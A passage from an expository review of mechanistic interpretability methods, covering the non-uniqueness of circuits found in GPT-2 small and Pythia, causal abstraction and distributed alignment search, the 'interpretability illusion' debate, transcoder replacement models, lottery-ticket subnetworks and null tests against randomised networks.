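where $E$ is the number of components, $s$ the number in each circuit, $B$ the most that one component can add, $\delta$ the tolerance and $D$ the number of output values compared. In GPT-2 small, $E$ is 156. If one component can change an output by as much as the tolerance, the condition holds only up to a $D$ of about 20, which is enough for ten prompts with two logits each. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits match each other, which two useless circuits could do. The proof assumes separately that they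 match the model. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for rivals than the theorem is.

### Different circuits that work on the same inputs

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. In their copying task, the model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. They used words from four bands, based on how common the words were in the model's training data, and a mixture of the bands. Using ACDC, they extracted three circuits for each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

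In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. So most of the variation between circuits was unrelated to word frequency.

The circuits also worked on one another's inputs. The researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added edges that appeared in only one condition. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the words for which ACDC had selected them, which suggests that they were not specialised. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy.

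To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in a case built to contain them. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, they again found different circuits that worked across frequency bands.

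Makou and colleagues also showed that a circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the scoring method. Many studies use node-level scoring, which keeps every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. The researchers scored the edges shared by all five conditions this way, and again with only those edges kept. Accuracy was higher with node-level scoring, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where it was about 97% rather than 12%. In the largest model, the components were nearly sufficient when they kept all their outgoing edges, but the shared edges alone were not.

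Node-level scoring doesn't always raise a circuit's score, because the extra connections can also hinder the circuit, as they did in Miller and colleagues' tests of the hand-found IOI circuit.

### Different settings and conflicting reports

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) considers the problem in the context of regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit would be poor evidence of that logic if two competent analysts, using the same software with different reasonable settings, would report different results.

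The experiment searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Only 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program then labelled each circuit by where it mainly lay (early, middle or late layers) and by its size (small, medium or large).

The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement described a large circuit mainly in the early layers and came from 41.1% of the circuits. The next most common described a small circuit mainly in the late layers and came from 28.5%. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Fixing the measure of success lowered the rate of conflict to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the layers of circuits of the same size, the rate was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. The search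 therefore does find something, but analysts would still often disagree about where it is.

Mahale also compared which prompts the circuits got right, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two circuits agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed agreement was 60.3%, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale presents this result as a reply to Makou and colleagues, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

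### How far the two studies disagree

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Search method, ablation, measure and other settings |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Accuracy | At least 80% of the model's, in the four larger models | From 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% |
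| Agreement on individual prompts | 78% to 93%, in the four larger models | 60% |

Many of Mahale's circuits don't do the task. About a third have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits perform at about chance. Two circuits performing at chance will succeed on different prompts. About half of the 7,561 circuits also qualified based on how much damage removing them causes, which doesn't test whether they can do the task alone.

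Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the larger circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time. These circuits agreed on as many as 92% of prompts, but their mistakes fell in different places. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found may be no different in this respect. In the four larger models, average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. If the mistakes were unrelated, two circuits with 88% accuracy would agree on

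$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$$

of the prompts, and two with 96% accuracy on about 92%. The observed range was 78% to 93%. Agreement on individual prompts therefore adds little support to the idea of "one mechanism". The better evidence is that the edges help across frequency bands and that a shared set of edges recovers nearly all of the accuracy.

The studies also differ in that Makou and colleagues kept the ablation method and the measure of success fixed, while Mahale changed both. Whether a circuit works with mean ablation is a different question from whether it works with zero ablation. The ablation method and the choice of replacement prompts together explained about 79% of the variation in the size of Mahale's circuits. Some of the conflicting statements could therefore all be true if each named its settings.

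The results suggest that circuits found under similar conditions can have similar average accuracy, though they may make different mistakes. Circuits found under different conditions can differ much more. This is a serious problem for Mahale's analysts, because a statement such as "the early layers do this" omits the conditions.

### Why repeated searches give different answers

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced part of the variation to the scores that search algorithms use. They measured the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With attribution patching, which only estimates these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. So the importance of an edge itself varies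 between prompts, and the approximation adds noise.

An average over enough prompts is reliable even if the scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But the search has to turn each edge's continuous score into a decision to keep or drop that edge. If it keeps the top 1,000 edges, a tiny change in the scores can swap the 1,000th for the 1,001st.

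Results from Makou and colleagues fit this explanation. They ranked the edges again with a different method. Edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions were well inside the cutoff, while edges it had selected in only one were mostly near or beyond it. These single-condition edges were also unstable, with about 90% appearing in just one of three extractions.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from a set of prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out. They tested three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits from different samples overlapped by 56% on average. The circuits also gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts, so many of them reproduced the model's behavior poorly.

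The same caution applies to some of the paper's most striking comparisons. In the instruction-following version of Llama, changing the settings could reduce the overlap between two IOI circuits to 7%, but the IOI circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. A comparison on the Greater-Than task is stronger evidence, because the two circuits shared only three edges and each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts.

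Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when researchers resample the prompts. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting at least three circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their experiments. An edge that keeps reappearing is less likely to be an accident of one search, but neither practice shows that a circuit is unique. For example, the 11 edges that appear in all of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits might be missing from circuits that another method finds.

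### What is left of a claim about a circuit

GPT-2 small contains *a* circuit that does IOI if at least one circuit passes the stated test. Circuit A and circuit B are each evidence for this claim, and the existence of rivals doesn't weaken it. Someone who wants a small part that can replace the model on these prompts can use either circuit.

Rivals do undermine some conclusions drawn from such a circuit. Two models that yield different circuits may still work in the same way, since two searches of a single model can differ as much. And describing how A reaches its answers isn't enough to explain how GPT-2 does, because B may reach the same answers differently.

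We also can't yet conclude that GPT-2 has many independent mechanisms for IOI. Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may differ: the search is unstable, several circuits pass the same test, or the model itself has several independent pathways. They think their results support the first two but don't settle the third. A and B don't settle it either. If they were independent pathways in the intact model, removing A should leave B working, as happens with the two copying units in the small OR network. Instead, the model fails when A is removed, even though 93% of B's edges remain.

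## Evidence from swapping internal states and substituting parts

Comparing outputs on ordinary prompts can't show whether a circuit and its model take the same steps. To test a claim in the algorithm sense, researchers write down the steps they think the network takes, interfere with one of them, and check whether the answer changes as it should if they are right.

### Swapping the first sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A person might add the first two and then add the third, so the hypothesis is that the network does the same:

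$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{answer} = S + z$$

The researcher also has to guess which part $L$ of the network's state holds $S$. To test the guess, they run the network on one input, the source, and save the value of $L$. They then run it on another input, the base, with $L$ set to the saved value. This is called an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, but the researcher uses the hypothesis to predict exactly what the answer should become.

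Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 6, 9. If $L$ holds the first sum, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 6, and the network should answer 13. Other hypotheses about $L$ predict other answers:

| What $L$ holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| $x$ | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| $x + y$ | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| $x + z$ | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| $y + z$ | 15 + 1 = 16 |
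| $x + y + z$ | 19 |

Without the swap, the network answers 6 for the base and 19 for the source whichever row is true.

An answer of 13 still doesn't prove that the network has added $x$ and $y$ by this point. $L$ might hold the two numbers separately, with a later layer doing all the addition. Swapping $L$ would then replace both numbers and also give 13. A researcher can check this by looking for a smaller part of $L$ that changes the answer to 9 when swapped, which would mean that $x$ is still separate. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison at each layer of GPT-2 small. It considers five possible states: all three numbers are separate, one of the three pairs has been added, or the sum is complete.

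An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network's state and interventions on the variables have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network. For the single variable $S$, this requires

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$. The left side is the network's answer on the base when $L$ has its value from the source, and the right side is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Trained networks seldom pass on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and the published version of the same theory, Geiger (2025), allow for partial matches of this kind and treat several other methods, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders,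 as special cases. The swap can also serve as a training signal: *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to make a network adopt a chosen algorithm.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests the same kind of hypothesis in reverse. If the hypothesis correctly identifies which information matters, replacing an activation with another that carries the same information should not change the model's behaviour.

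For example, 1 + 6 and 4 + 3 are both 7. If $L$ holds only $x + y$, then a network given 1, 6, 3 should still output 10 when $L$ takes its value from a run on 4, 3, 9. If $L$ holds $x$ instead, the output will rise to 13. A full test makes every replacement that the hypothesis allows, throughout the network, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Ordinary resample ablation of a circuit's complement is a simple case, in which the hypothesis is only that the complement doesn't matter.

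The score depends on how much the hypothesis allows to be replaced. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it always passes and explains nothing. A high score is more impressive when the hypothesis allows large changes.

### When neurons share a variable

Both methods need to know where a variable is, and it may not be in any one neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and reports whether both are 1:

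$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \quad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b, \quad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

A positive output means "true". If $h_1$ holds $a$, copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the output true. But the copied value is 0.60 and $h_2$ is still 0.94, so the output is −0.26, which means "false".

The network does represent $a$ separately, but along a direction that combines the two neurons, $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$. Replacing only the part of the state that lies along this direction gives $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. The output is now 0.08, which counts as true, as the hypothesis predicts.

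Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a rotation of the activation space until swaps along the chosen directions give the answers the algorithm predicts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to look for the position signal, which indicates whether the repeated name came first or second, in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero) gave an interchange accuracy of about 70%, compared with 48% in the combined output of that layer's attention heads. No head scored above 0% on its own, and the two S-inhibition heads in that layer together scored less than 20%.

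These scores suggest that the variable is encoded in the heads' combined output rather than in any single head. The component that best fits this step of the algorithm is a direction in the residual stream. A single head may still contribute, because interchange accuracy counts only swaps that change the model's answer, and a head that moves the model halfway to a different answer scores zero.

### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

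A learned direction can give the predicted answers even if the network doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input $x$ through three units:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit $h_2$ is connected to the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

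Now take a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. A patch along it measures how much the two inputs differ in this direction and changes both units by the same amount. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the difference comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch spreads it over both units:

| What the patch replaces | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
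| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction combining $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch produces the same output as replacing $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ normally contributes anything. It works by giving $h_2$ a value that no input would produce.

Transformers can have many such directions. In each MLP of GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the IOI position signal in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important. They used pairs of prompts with the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the correct name's lead over the other name each patch removed, where 100% means the two names are level.

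| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing the MLP's activation along the direction removes nearly half of the lead, but replacing its entire activation slightly increases the lead. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream doesn't have these problems. Its "disconnected" part is only the part that the three name movers can't read, so it can still have a small effect through other heads.

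The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little. Makelov and colleagues show that the edits work almost like changes along a single direction, and that those changes almost completely fail when the disconnected part is removed. Such an edit can create a pathway to the new answer in a layer even if that layer never stored the old one.

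### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, argue that these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. They first apply the test for disconnected parts to $h_3$, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction of $h_3$ splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)$$

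The first part has no effect on the output, because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the genuine direction looks like an illusion.

However, the calculation leaves the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the second part to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes the effect they describe. The test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling. The network has only one output, so only one direction matters, and the test patches along the same line in both cases. An MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test could distinguish directions there.

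A deeper objection is that the toy network doesn't have a single correct description. Wu and colleagues compare it to computing

$$x - x + x$$

where one could say that either the first or the last $x$ carries the input to the output. The network with output $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$ has the same ambiguity. Makelov and colleagues accept this about their toy example, since rotating the hidden units swaps the genuine direction with the illusory one. But they think it is implausible that real models contain so many pairs of signals that exactly cancel. They expect a direction like this in every MLP that lies between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream.

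The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The direction in the MLP changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually contribute to the same task, so moving the lead by nearly half is a large effect for one component. Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the experiments on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and didn't test it on others. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI result, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction with new names, objects and templates.

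The −8% is the most useful figure for claims about parts. If the MLP carried the position signal to the answer on these prompts, replacing its whole activation should have moved the model towards the wrong name. Someone could use the direction inside the MLP to control the model, but that direction is poor evidence of what the MLP normally does.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The residual stream also contains a surprise: one direction removed 140.7% of the lead, more than the 123.6% from replacing the entire state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, a patch along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

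$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If one splits the internal state into perpendicular directions, the effects of replacing each direction add up to the effect of replacing the whole state. Replacing one direction can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole state only if replacing the others together shifts the output the opposite way.

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Replacing the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. Patching along the halfway direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole state because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the change of input does not affect. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, replacing the whole state has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction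 still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz checked how common the problem is in six small language models. DAS is usually trained to increase the probability of the predicted answer, which favors directions with exaggerated effects. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, replacing only the part of the state along the learned direction moved the output significantly more than replacing the whole state. At 4,300 sites, this partial replacement had an effect even though replacing the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with a second site. Most of these effects were small.

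They then changed only the training objective. At the last state before the output, replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. With the usual objective, the median effect of the learned direction at that state was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, the median was within 3% of that effect. Most of the excess therefore comes from how DAS is trained rather than from how the network works.

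Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, isn't enough to remove this problem. On IOI prompts with new templates, the usual version of DAS still had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in all 13 models with results for that test. Comparing each learned direction with a whole-state swap is a better check, because the whole-state swap involves no training.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

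DAS allows only rotations, which assumes that variables lie along straight directions. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

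1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

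The theorem covers only swaps with values that some combination of inputs can produce, as in the usual experiments. It holds, roughly, because the state still identifies the input and can still lead to any answer, so a sufficiently complicated map can match the state to the algorithm. For the network that adds three numbers, one map could rewrite the state as $x + y$ and $z$, and another as $x$ and $y + z$. With suitable maps, both algorithms would pass every swap.

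The theorem's last assumption is that the network and the algorithm already give the same outputs for the same inputs. When the assumptions hold, an unrestricted test of their steps always succeeds, so passing it gives no evidence of sameness beyond the matching outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also found that such maps can be learned in practice. They used an algorithm for IOI that works out the order of the names and then picks the answer. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. The trained model with 410 million parameters also reached 100% at nearly every stage of its training, even though it only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters can't do IOI, but the maps still matched the algorithm to them fairly well. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can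 do the task. The map appears to supply the missing ability, much as a powerful decoder can perform part of the computation that researchers attribute to a neuron.

The maps' interchange accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that hadn't appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an alignment should work on unseen inputs before anyone treats it as an explanation. They also suggest reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map, or using only linear maps when there is reason to think that the relevant variables are linear. Linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress more closely, which seems to favour them, but the researchers say that they can't justify this preference formally. The excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured all came from linear maps, so linearity isn't enough on its own.

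### How certain the scores are

Even a well-designed swap gives only an estimate, because nobody can test every pair of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, requires researchers to state which inputs and which swaps a score covers, and then puts statistical bounds on it. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the number of tests needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$:

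$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, this is 738 tests for an error of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for an error of 1 point.

The formula is valid only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice, they often check the results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough, which makes lucky scores more likely. Asiaee uses bounds that stay valid however often researchers check the results. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that are likely to fail, and the method then reweights the results so that the score still describes the original mix of swaps.

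On IOI, Asiaee copied the activations of selected heads from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt. Copying three name movers recovered 96.4% of the right name's lead, and 110 tests were enough to establish that the figure was above 90%. This doesn't mean that three heads can do IOI on their own, because the copied activations depended on earlier heads that had already determined where the name movers should attend.

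The other experiment compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with compressed versions that each kept half of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, Asiaee chose some of the kept units at random, replaced their values in both networks with their values from another image, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

| Compression method | Each unit has a 10% chance of a swap | Each unit has a 50% chance of a swap |
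|---|---|---|
| Replacing units with learned combinations of others | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |

Someone who tried only the milder swaps would conclude that both compressed networks are nearly perfect substitutes. Running more mild swaps would make that conclusion more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem, which appears only under more severe swaps. Asiaee says that the method certifies an estimate and can't show that the chosen test captures the network's mechanism.

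### Replacing parts with readable stand-ins

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that should answer certain questions about the original. Some surrogates can run inside the network in place of one of its parts. The most common are transcoders, which learn to produce an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, which makes the features easier to interpret.

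In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a transcoder to replace every MLP in a language model, leaving the attention heads in place. Each of the transcoder's features reads from one layer and can contribute to the replacement outputs for that layer's MLP and all later ones. The researchers call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. That is impressive with every MLP replaced, but the transcoder clearly can't do everything the MLPs do.

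To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. It reuses the original's attention patterns and normalisation values for that prompt, and adds an error term at each layer and token position:

$$\text{error} = \text{MLP output} - \text{transcoder output}$$

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features and error terms contribute to one another and to the answer. The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 by two pathways came from such a graph.

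The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence that the features perform the model's computation. A transcoder that always output 0 would match just as well, because the error terms would equal the MLPs' full outputs. The size and influence of the errors are more informative, since they show how much the features leave unexplained. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. In IOI, for example, much of what the circuit does is direct the name movers' attention to "Mary", and a graph with fixed attention patterns can't explain how that happens.

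Even a transcoder with no error might work differently from the MLP. Suppose two signals, $p$ and $q$, are always equal in the training text, and the MLP reads $p$ while the transcoder reads $q$. Their outputs are identical on that text, but if a researcher changes $p$ alone, only the MLP's output changes.

Features that write to later layers can also skip steps. If a model adds $x$ and $y$ in one layer and then adds $z$ in the next, a single set of features could read all three numbers and write the total directly to the second layer's output. The substitute would still output 6 for 1, 2, 3 and 19 for 4, 6, 9, but it would never compute $x + y$. Ameisen and colleagues recognise that a replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model, so they also change features' activity inside the original and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

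## Evidence from random, hand-built and sparsely trained networks

Nobody knows for certain which parts of GPT-2 small perform IOI in the intact model, so researchers can't check a circuit against the right answer. But they can run the same methods on networks where they know the answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no mechanism for a task. If researchers build or train a network to follow a particular algorithm, they know in advance what a method should find.

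### Working subnetworks in untrained networks

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a randomly weighted network contains a small subnetwork that, if trained alone, would match the accuracy of the trained full network. They found such "winning tickets" by training a network, removing its smallest weights and resetting the others to their random starting values.

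Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found subnetworks that work without any training of the weights. Their algorithm gives every weight a score and switches on only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. If $Z_u$ is the output of neuron $u$, the input to neuron $v$ is

$$I_v = \sum_u h_{uv}\, w_{uv}\, Z_u$$

where $h_{uv}$ is 1 if the weight $w_{uv}$ is on and 0 if it is off. The search adjusts the scores, and so changes which weights are on, but it never changes a weight.

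They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 30% of the weights on. The random weights within each layer differed only in sign.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Part of a random ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
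| Part of a random Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The network in the last row performs as well as the one in the first, although nobody trained any of its weights. It is part of a larger random network that doesn't perform the function as a whole, because the outputs are random when almost all the weights are on.

A tiny example shows how this can happen. Suppose four units each copy the input $x$, and the output is

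$$y = x - x + x - x = 0$$

The network copies its input with only the first unit and reverses the input's sign with only the second, but the whole network does neither. Similarly, deleting letters from a long enough random string can produce a sentence, but the sentence comes from the choice of deletions.

In the ImageNet experiment, everything the subnetwork has learned about photographs must likewise come from the choice of weights, since the weights themselves are random. The choice of 30% of the network's 69 million weights can hold about 60 million bits of information. Ramanujan and colleagues also found, on a smaller set of images, that accuracy was highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. The number of possible subnetworks is greatest near the middle of that range. Widening the network also improved accuracy, even when they kept the subnetwork the same size, because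 the search then had more subnetworks to choose from.

The same calculation is a useful check on circuits in trained models. Yu and colleagues found a standalone IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by removing both edges and weights, keeping 1.79% of roughly 85 million weights. Choosing which weights to keep can encode about 11 million bits. When they removed only edges, choosing which edges to keep could encode about 6,000 bits. These upper limits don't show that either search added anything to the model. But a search over edges has far less capacity to build a new mechanism than a search over weights, so the edge-only circuit is better evidence about the model.

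### Why large random networks contain so many functions

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that such subnetworks have to exist if the random network is large enough. Take any target network $F$ with $l$ layers of ReLU neurons and weights that aren't too large. A random network with $2l$ layers and enough neurons per layer almost certainly contains a subnetwork $\tilde G$ for which

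$$|\tilde G(x) - F(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ up to a fixed size. The number of neurons required grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with $1/\varepsilon$. The subnetwork itself has about as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.3. Any number equals its positive part minus the positive part of its negative, so

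$$0.3x = \text{ReLU}(0.3x) - \text{ReLU}(-0.3x)$$

A random neuron with incoming weight $W$ and outgoing weight $u$ contributes $u\,\text{ReLU}(Wx)$. If one neuron happens to have weights 0.6 and 0.5, and another has −0.4 and −0.75, then together they give

$$0.5\,\text{ReLU}(0.6x) - 0.75\,\text{ReLU}(-0.4x) = 0.3x$$

Any particular neuron is unlikely to have suitable weights, but among enough neurons, some will come close. The last step is to keep those and remove everything else. Repeating this for every weight reproduces a whole layer of the target. Each target layer requires two random layers, so the random network has to be twice as deep.

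The target can be any network of the right kind, so a large enough random network contains both a subnetwork that does a task and another that gives the opposite answer on every input. Therefore, one cannot infer what the whole random network does from the fact that it contains a subnetwork that does the task.

Two further results, both from Malach and colleagues, limit this worry. The first is that finding the best subnetwork is computationally hard in general, so a good subnetwork may exist without any practical search being able to find it. The second is that removing whole neurons is less powerful than removing single weights. In a network with one hidden layer, removing neurons can achieve only what training the final layer and leaving the hidden neurons random could achieve, which isn't enough to approximate even a single ReLU neuron efficiently. Neither theorem covers transformers,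 but they suggest that a circuit of whole attention heads is less likely to be a product of the search than a circuit of selected weights.

With a random classifier, the problem is easy to notice because the whole network fails. GPT-2 small can do IOI, so it may be harder to notice when a circuit reaches the same answer by a method that the search put together. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit may be an example, since it probably picks the name in a way the intact model doesn't.

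### Dead salmons and null tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. Some brain regions seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some locations passed by chance.

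The paper collects similar results from AI. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can still look plausible after its weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders find features that look interpretable in random transformers. Probes can decode information from random networks, and exhaustive searches of tiny random networks find circuits. Sutter and colleagues found that causal abstraction fails in the same way if the map from activations to variables is flexible enough.

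The paper separates four reasons why an explanation can be wrong:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary settings | A circuit changes when researchers resample the prompts |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | Researchers look for a single neuron, but the variable is spread over many |
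| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits each do the task alone |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is about something else | A probe can read sentiment, and researchers report that the network uses it |

More data helps with the first failure but not the third, because more precise measurement can't distinguish two circuits that both pass a test perfectly. The paper recommends reporting both circuits or requiring them to pass further tests. For example, in the network with two copying units, only the circuit with both units reacts as the network does when researchers force a single unit to 1.

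To guard against explanations that would also fit an untrained network, the paper proposes a null test. Researchers run the whole method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised versions of it, then calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 randomised networks scores as well as the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

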